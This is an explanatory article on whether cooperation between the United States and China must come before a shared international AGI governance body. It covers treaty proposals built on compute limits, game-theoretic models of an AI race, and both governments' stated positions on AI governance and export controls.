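# Cooperation among AI powers as a precondition for a shared AGI governance body

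## What would a shared AGI body do, and which countries would it need?

A shared AGI body is a proposed international organisation with authority over the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), to which both the United States and China would belong. None existed as of December 2026. Since 2023, researchers have published designs ranging from a panel that writes scientific reports to a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on building the technology. Because the two countries whose membership matters most are rivals, a central question is whether they must cooperate before such a body can exist, or whether the body could help them cooperate. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security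 risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary widely. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, sets a higher bar, reserving the term for systems at human level in all cognitive domains. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, although the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

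A treaty has to state in advance what it forbids, and "AGI" is too vague for that. Most drafters therefore regulate compute, meaning the computing work that goes into a model and the chips that perform it. They count the work in single arithmetic operations (FLOP) and the chips in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. Unlike ideas, chips are physical, expensive and easy to count. But compute is an imperfect measure of ability, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b of August 2025 took about a quarter of the computing work that GPT-4 had taken two years earlier, yet it scores about 140 on the group's index of capabilities, against 126 for GPT-4. A fixed compute limit will let through steadily more capable models as methods improve, and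 Hausenloy and colleagues accept that their limit would have to fall over time.

### Four functions, from least to most demanding

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on what international bodies might do, lists eight functions, including safety research, setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, and groups them into four model institutions. To study cooperation, it helps to sort these functions instead by how much a member must reveal and how much freedom it loses.

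Exchanging information would require the least from members. Ho and colleagues described a Commission on Frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts assess evidence without prescribing policy. Members would nominate experts and choose which findings to share, without giving up any authority. The UN's scientific panel does similar work, and the direct line that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026, for warnings of serious AI incidents, is a more limited form of exchange. Research on the risks of advanced AI is sparse, whereas the latest climate assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, so an AI panel would have less settled science to limit the influence of member states' politics. Joint safety research would require more from members, because researchers need access to the models themselves,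 which Ho and colleagues thought they might struggle to get.

A body that sets standards needs to know what rules each member imposes on its developers and, if it monitors compliance, whether the member enforces those rules. A member may be formally free to ignore the standards, but in practice it loses some of its freedom to be laxer than its neighbours. Ho and colleagues point to civil aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack international certification, and suggest that states could similarly bar AI imports from uncertified jurisdictions. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering that many states follow without being full members. They see slowness as the weakness of this approach. International standards take a long time to negotiate, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago is now outdated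 and widely available.

Inspection and licensing would place serious demands on members. In the mildest version, a member reports on itself, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. In the most demanding version, foreign inspectors look for large data centres and go inside them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected consensus to get harder as inspection became more intrusive, because states fear both that others will cheat in secret and that inspections will reveal their own secrets to adversaries.

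The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from November 2025, is an example of the strict end. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, a model from March 2023, so the agreement would stop the training of new frontier models but leave existing ones in use. Members would have to disclose where their AI chips are and let inspectors verify how they are being used, at first through continuous physical access. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

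That last rule would make a small unmonitored cluster a slow way to break the ban. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at its peak. If it manages half of that in real use, 16 of them need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The same cluster would pass the lower limit of 10²² in about a week, so enforcing that limit would require something other than counting chips.

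Better algorithms could defeat any limit on compute, so the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would endanger verification. A member would give up the right to decide alone how large a model its companies may train, and some control over what its scientists may study. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would also give up its technological lead.

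The most demanding function is to build AGI jointly. MAGIC, a consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in October 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay under a compute limit, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested figure. Signatory governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and would verify one another's enforcement. They would also cut off chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. MAGIC's facility would be disconnected from the internet and located in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, under secrecy agreements backed by prison terms.

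In return, members would share in the results, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries, but not all of them would see the research. To keep dangerous work secure, Hausenloy and colleagues favour having many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the laboratory. A country could therefore give up its right to build advanced AI and learn little about what the consortium was building. That may be a fair bargain for a small state with no prospect of a frontier model of its own. For the United States or China, it would mean closing down its leading AI projects and trusting an institution it does not control. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility, but they sketch a sequence in which the United States and a few other countries first impose national moratoria, then turn these into a treaty and found the consortium.

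Both 2023 papers are now of historical interest. Miotti and Wasil, in *Taking control* (2023), soon paired the proposed consortium, MAGIC, with a global cap on compute. By March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional safety treaty, listed a range of alternatives, including a framework convention on global AI challenges and a scheme to certify jurisdictions. Scher and colleagues keep MAGIC's ban and its control of chips but reject its central idea, a joint project to build the technology. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values, and that an international institution would not know either. Their proposed decision-making body is an Executive Council that would start with two members, the United States and China.

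### Why the United States and China

The case for starting with those two depends on where the chips are and who makes the best models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. An earlier Epoch AI count measured the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025 and put about three-quarters of it in the United States and 15% in China. The two counts measure different things, so the lower Chinese figure doesn't prove that China's share fell.

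China's share is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimates. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones even with rented chips included.

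Chinese developers do better on models than these figures suggest. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counts 50 leading models from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026). The commentator Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

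The size of the gap between the best American and Chinese models is disputed, largely because sources measure it differently. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November the best American model scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Chinese one 47, a shortfall of 28%. Such percentages depend on how a test's makers space out its scores, and a negotiator cannot tell from them how soon one country could do what the other does now.

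Estimates of China's lag behind the United States agree more closely when they are given in months. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware reports that it could grow to nine as the United States closes chip-rental loopholes and American companies make it harder to train on their models' output. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the usual figure, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for a time before release. These estimates have not settled the argument in Washington. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown China behind, while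 commentators keep saying it is about to catch up.

China's lag of six to nine months is short compared with the time treaties usually take, which is the main reason to think neither country can be left out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would reach the same point in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The six-month estimate may be too pessimistic. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories owe much of their speed to following American ones, by training on the output of American models and reusing proven methods, and would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. If so, an American halt would slow China down as well, but a Chinese programme outside the agreement would still get there eventually. A body without the United States would,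 on Epoch AI's measure, have no authority over any model now at the frontier.

The term "AI powers" covers states that can build frontier models and a few more that can block others from building them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Japan and the Netherlands already restrict what their firms may sell to Chinese chipmakers. A body that rationed chips would need these places to cooperate, though one that only exchanged information would not. Scher and colleagues nevertheless expect nearly every other state to follow once the United States and China lead, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure or, if that fails, pressured by sanctions.

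### Three meanings of "precondition"

People who call cooperation between the United States and China a precondition for a shared AGI body may be making any of three claims.

One view is that states cannot create the body until the two governments have agreed on something substantial, such as a limit on training or a right to inspect. For example, the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have no members without a prior agreement between its first two.

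Another is about functioning. Here the body can be set up, whether among like-minded states or with both rivals signing a charter, but it cannot do its work while either rival withholds information, refuses inspectors or keeps building outside the rules. Ho and colleagues made a similar point when they wrote that a governance organisation's impact depends on states adopting its standards or agreeing to monitoring. They also warned that a club of aligned countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later.

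According to the remaining claim, neither cooperation nor the institution has to come first. A modest institution makes a little cooperation possible, that experience gives both sides some reason to risk more, and the institution gains stronger powers as they do. If so, "precondition" is the wrong word, and the practical question is which small step can lead to a larger one.

The answer may differ for the four functions. Two governments that distrust each other can exchange warnings about accidents, perhaps through an office they set up for the purpose. They seem much less likely to close their own frontier laboratories in favour of a joint one without a good deal of agreement beforehand.

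## Why might rivals fail to cooperate when both would gain?

Two governments can end up racing to build AGI even if neither is reckless and both would prefer that neither raced. Each may doubt that the other will hold back, or see an advantage in continuing while the other holds back. A shared AGI body would need to reassure its members if the obstacle is doubt, but change what they could gain by cheating if it is the temptation to continue.

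Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can separate these two obstacles. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or to race, without knowing what the other will decide. The table shows what one country gets in each case, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. The payoffs are the same for its rival.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
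|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 (stag hunt) or 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 2 |

If the payoff from racing alone is 3, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag by working together, though each can catch a hare alone and may do that if he expects the others to leave. Each country does best to restrain itself if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can gain by changing course alone.

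If a country gets 5 by racing while its rival holds back, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) trace the game to two mathematicians who worked at RAND in 1950. In the standard story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both kept silent. In the table, a country gets 5 rather than 4 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 2 rather than 0 by racing against one that races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, though they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

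Trust helps only in the stag hunt. Let *t* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*t* on average, and racing is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or 2 + *t*. Restraint is better when *t* is above 2/3, so a country that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back still does better by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 3*t*, which is more than 4*t* at every level of trust, even when the rival is certain to keep its word.

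Suppose there is a probability *d* of catching a lone racer in time for the other side to respond, after which both get the mutual-racing payoff of 2. The restrained country now gets 2*d* on average instead of 0, and in the stag hunt the lone racer gets 3 − *d* instead of 3. The trust required for restraint becomes (2 − 2*d*)/(3 − *d*). It falls from 0.67 without detection to 0.40 when *d* is 0.5, and to about 0.18 when *d* is 0.8.

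Detection also changes the prisoner's dilemma by lowering a cheat's average payoff to 5 − 3*d*. When *d* is above one-third, this is less than the 4 from mutual restraint, so the game becomes a stag hunt. The required trust is then (2 − 2*d*)/(1 + *d*), which is 0.67 at *d* = 0.5 and 0.22 at *d* = 0.8.

If cheating is fairly likely to be caught, two governments could each think the other will probably cheat and still do best to hold back. That counts against the view that deep trust has to come before any institution, although the governments would first have to agree to monitoring. The calculation is optimistic because it counts only detection that comes early enough to act on and leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

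### The security dilemma

States find it hard to trust each other partly because no higher authority can make them keep their promises. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how, as a result, steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. For example, a country may build data centres only because it fears falling behind. Its rival sees the data centres but not the motive, and builds more of its own.

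Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to work out what makes cooperation more likely: each side gains a lot from mutual cooperation, gains little from exploiting the other, loses little if exploited, does badly under mutual hostility, and expects the other to cooperate. That expectation is *t*, and the other four conditions correspond to the payoffs in the table. In the stag hunt, changing any one of those payoffs by one point in favor of cooperation lowers the required trust from two-thirds to a half.

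One of the four is what a country gets when it holds back and its rival races. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should become resilient enough to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. They offer this as an alternative to winning the race or slowing it. But resilience would also make restraint less risky, because a country that could live with coming second would have less to fear if its rival cheated.

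Jervis also argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. With AI, the two postures are hard to tell apart, since a model that finds flaws in software can help to repair a network or to break into it. It is less clear whether attack has the advantage. It would if the first superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear forces, and much of the argument for racing depends on the assumption that it could.

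### Why repeated play may not help

Countries deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation worthwhile even when it would not be in a single round. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, examined how reciprocity can lead to cooperation in repeated games and how states might lengthen "the shadow of the future". States must also be able to tell cooperation from cheating so that they can punish cheating.

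Suppose that in the table's prisoner's dilemma, each side holds back until the other races, then races in every later round, a strategy known as a grim trigger. A country that races first gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, whereas one that keeps holding back gets 4 each time. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one in three. But if both sides know which round will be the last, both will race in it, because neither can be punished afterward. Since nothing they do earlier can change that, neither has a reason to hold back in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every round before it.

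AGI may be a last round of this kind. If the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage, its rival may never get the chance to retaliate. A player who could cheat and keep collecting 5 in every later round would have no reason to fear punishment.

Abraham and colleagues modelled a contest between two countries in which AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, each country earns smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI. If both must choose a pace and stick to it, mutual caution is stable when

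((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

*p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. *A* and *B* are the rewards for building it first and second, *x* is a cautious country's chance of building it before one that accelerates, and *c* is the damage both suffer if either accelerates. On the right, *C* is the ordinary return when both are cautious, and *F* is the return to a country that accelerates alone.

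Suppose the long bracket, the net temptation to go for the prize, is 10. If *p*, the chance that AGI arrives in each round, is 1%, caution needs to bring only about 0.1 more than acceleration in ordinary returns. If *p* is 50%, caution needs to bring 10 more. Cooperation built on the rewards of everyday dealings therefore weakens as AGI comes to look imminent, which is when a shared body would matter most. The calculation may be too hopeful, because it assumes *p* is the same whether or not the countries accelerate, and racing would presumably make AGI arrive sooner.

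Root (2026), another RAND author, begins *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most growth, but both countries choose sabotage. In his model, repeated rounds make the competition worse, as does the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation, in the form of support for non-proliferation, appear only when he includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

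### How racing wears down safety

A developer can race to a greater or lesser degree, for example by taking somewhat fewer precautions than it would like. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of how far teams would cut safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise ends in disaster.

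A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

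With *μ* = 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and 80% for five. Halving the enmity brings the two-team risk to zero. A higher *μ* also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that building trust, merging projects and working on approaches that reward skill over risk-taking would all make the race safer. They also find that adding competitors reduces the danger in some cases when teams know only their own capability.

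Surprisingly, more information can increase the risk of disaster in this model. For two bitter enemies with *μ* = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows nothing can only act on its average chance of winning.

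This result seems to be a problem for a body whose first task would be to exchange information, but it applies only to information about how capable rivals are. The model contains no promises, so teams can't learn whether a rival is keeping one. An AGI body might do harm by publishing how close each country is to a breakthrough, and do good by confirming that each is under an agreed limit, but in practice the same inspection could reveal both. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

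### A trust problem or a prisoner's dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most direct case for treating the race as a trust problem. They grant the assumptions behind the argument for an American race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that, if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

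A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished, or steal the research to keep pace. *The Manhattan Trap* treats this as a dilemma for the racer, since good security against theft makes an attack more likely. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and they would have little time to develop controls because a decisive advantage implies a sudden jump in ability. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other citizens, which could undermine the democracy the system was meant to defend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

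If racing is dangerous enough, even the winner does badly. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table swaps the last two, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did, but their text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a country does better on average by holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Verification could then be far from perfect and still be good enough, and they consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than a lack of technical means.

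A state might race to build superintelligence even if it fears losing control of it. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse that decision, even if neither country put humanity ahead of its national interest.

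The prospects for cooperation depend heavily on whether states want safety more than supremacy. A government that valued dominance for its own sake would see more benefit in racing alone, and if it preferred that to mutual restraint, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The size of the prize is also uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning would allow complete domination of the losers. A smaller prize would make racing alone less tempting and coming second less harmful.

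In the single-round version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Otherwise it is a coordination game, which here has the structure of a stag hunt. Suppose that being first rather than second is worth 100 (*A* − *B*), and that holding back while a rival accelerates cuts a country's chance of being first from 50% to 30% (*x*). The expected gain from accelerating alone is then 20, so mutual restraint is stable if the expected shared loss (*c*) is above 20. If the cautious country's chance fell only to 45%, a loss above 5 would be enough. Whether restraint is stable therefore depends on beliefs about how much speed a country gains by neglecting safety, as well as beliefs about catastrophe.

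*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a leader and a laggard. Each can pause or race, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, which it sets at 1. Its formulas give three outcomes when neither country is ahead, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low. If the harm is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to do the same. Above that, each pauses even without that trust.

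A large lead changes this. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both countries behave alike, it should pause even against a racing rival once the cost is above about 1. The trailing country keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. In this model, the trailing country is therefore harder to persuade to cooperate, whereas American debate tends to focus on whether the United States could accept giving up its lead.

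The model's assumptions favor moratoriums. It assumes that a pause removes all risk of catastrophe and that one of the two countries still goes on to win safely, so the countries give up very little by pausing together. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model's thresholds are more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for judging how close a moratorium is.

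Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion about fear. In his model, the first country to deploy AGI wins a prize if the system is safe, while a disaster harms both countries equally. The expected harm is the same whether a country deploys first or lets its rival do so, so it doesn't affect that choice. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, costs 1 to deploy, leaves nothing for the loser and would do 100 in damage to each country if it went wrong. A country would then gain by deploying before its rival if the prize were worth more than 2, but the prize would have to exceed 102 to justify deployment if the alternative were that neither country deployed. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

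These accounts differ less than they appear to, because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that, if one country waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of disaster. He therefore considers only the column of the payoff table in which the rival races, where racing is the better choice in both games. Katzke and Futerman, like Roussel and colleagues, ask whether the two countries could still reach the column in which the rival holds back. Tan makes the same distinction when he contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, which covers choices made before the race begins. If Tan's assumptions hold, fear of disaster will not be enough to make the two governments cooperate. Each would need evidence that the other is holding back, or an arrangement for sharing the prize, which Tan shows can remove the reason to deploy first.

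### What each side believes, and who decides

Most of these models assume that both countries see the risks the same way. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, and it is a serious one. Suppose a government's own payoffs are those of the stag hunt, but it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever happens. It can then put the chance of the rival's restraint at no more than 60%, which is below the two-thirds it needs, so it races even if the rival wanted restraint all along. Fear of losing control therefore does little to prevent a race unless each side knows that the other shares it.

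Fear of disaster can also make a country or company race harder if it thinks itself more careful than its rivals. Tan calls this extra incentive to go first a "saviour premium" and defines it as the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference in perceived safety. If a developer thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and a rival's has 50%, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100, the premium is 10, in the same units as the prize for going first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Since each developer can believe it is safer than the others, more alarm about AI can speed up the race.

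Those three are companies, and the models mostly treat a country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the choice of pace, while Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that leaders also have domestic goals, such as winning the next election, which can conflict with the country's long-term interest. Firms make it harder for a government to keep its word, even when it is sincere. If a country has four frontier developers, and each independently has a 90% chance of respecting a limit, the chance that all four respect it is only about 66%, just short of the two-thirds that the stag hunt requires without detection. A government could raise that chance by regulating its own companies, without waiting for its rival to agree.

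## What do the United States and China each want?

Whether the AI race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the two governments want from it, which both have discussed at length in public. Speeches are weak evidence of what leaders would accept in private, but they show which concessions would be embarrassing. American officials have rejected nearly everything a shared body might do beyond exchanging information. Chinese officials endorse global governance in general terms, but in the same speeches they don't offer to limit China's own frontier models.

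### Two national programmes

President Donald Trump's administration wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and other countries to build on American technology. The White House published an AI Action Plan for this purpose in July 2025. Two weeks later Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, described the plan as an effort to remain the leader and become "the global partner of choice" (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The White House offered "AI sovereignty" as the alternative, with the United States supplying the technology to its allies (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

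At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump again rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also described competition with China as a race that one side would win. On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in Shenzhen chaired by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Daily Jagran, 2026).

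China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in the same month as the American plan, and proposed a new international organisation alongside it. The organisation was launched in Shanghai in July 2026 as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In his speech at the launch, Xi described it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, which the Daily Jagran interprets as an attempt to give developing countries an alternative to expensive or proprietary Western systems.

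The United States and China both want to supply AI models to the rest of the world. A shared body that decided which models were safe to export would affect both their commercial competition and the risk of an accident, so each government has a reason to worry about who would run it.

### Pace, rules, the UN and loss of control

Neither government has proposed slowing down. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth". China's foreign ministry said on 15 September that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

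The day before, a spokesman for the ministry, Guo Jiakun, had responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wanted a global slowdown but also wanted the United States to keep its best chips from China. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He was objecting to how the essay treated China rather than refusing to slow down, so his reply doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a limit that bound both countries equally.

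The two governments disagree more openly about who should write the rules. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that Americans' elected representatives would regulate for them and that other countries should do the same for their own people. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. At the same session, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for an early global framework with broad support and a stronger voice for developing countries, according to 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. China might invoke that principle against foreign inspectors as readily as against American sanctions.

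China already has binding rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content, whereas Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China could therefore turn an international standard into domestic law by extending its existing rules, while the American administration would first have to reverse its position.

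China's foreign ministry calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Kratsios was willing to have governments share best practices at the UN, but said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China gives up little by taking its position for now, because no UN body has the power to inspect a Chinese laboratory. That position would be tested only if someone proposed a body with that power.

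The two countries are closest on loss of control. Xi said in Washington on 24 September that both were responsible for keeping AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Fu Cong called for emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for humans to keep the final decision over military uses. Trump has said the government will watch the technology closely. Kratsios told the Council that the government had worked with leading developers on testing new capabilities and had set up clearing houses for fixing software vulnerabilities. The two governments had enough common ground to agree on an incident channel that month.

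But Trump has also mocked the idea that AI could "kill us all", and on 14 September he called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Restraint in a stag hunt depends on each side believing that the other fears the same disaster. Chinese officials who take Trump at his word have little reason to believe that he fears it, even if American officials tell them in private that he does.

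### Chips and copied models

American export controls restrict what companies may sell to China, including advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. They are the only part of the rivalry in which the United States is directly trying to slow China down. Fu Cong seems to have had these policies in mind when he accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly.

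The controls do allow some sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

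Until recently, American law was unclear about chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the chips never enter China. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, released a rule to close this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

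The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company from China, or from about 20 other restricted destinations, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, and includes access through an intermediary. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to a restricted customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

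A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s without a licence. At half their peak speed, these chips would take about 15 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for all training runs. They would need about ten months to match the compute that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4, which is now an old model. The rule leaves room for medium-sized models but makes it hard to train frontier models on rented American chips, unless a company can spread the work over several unconnected sites.

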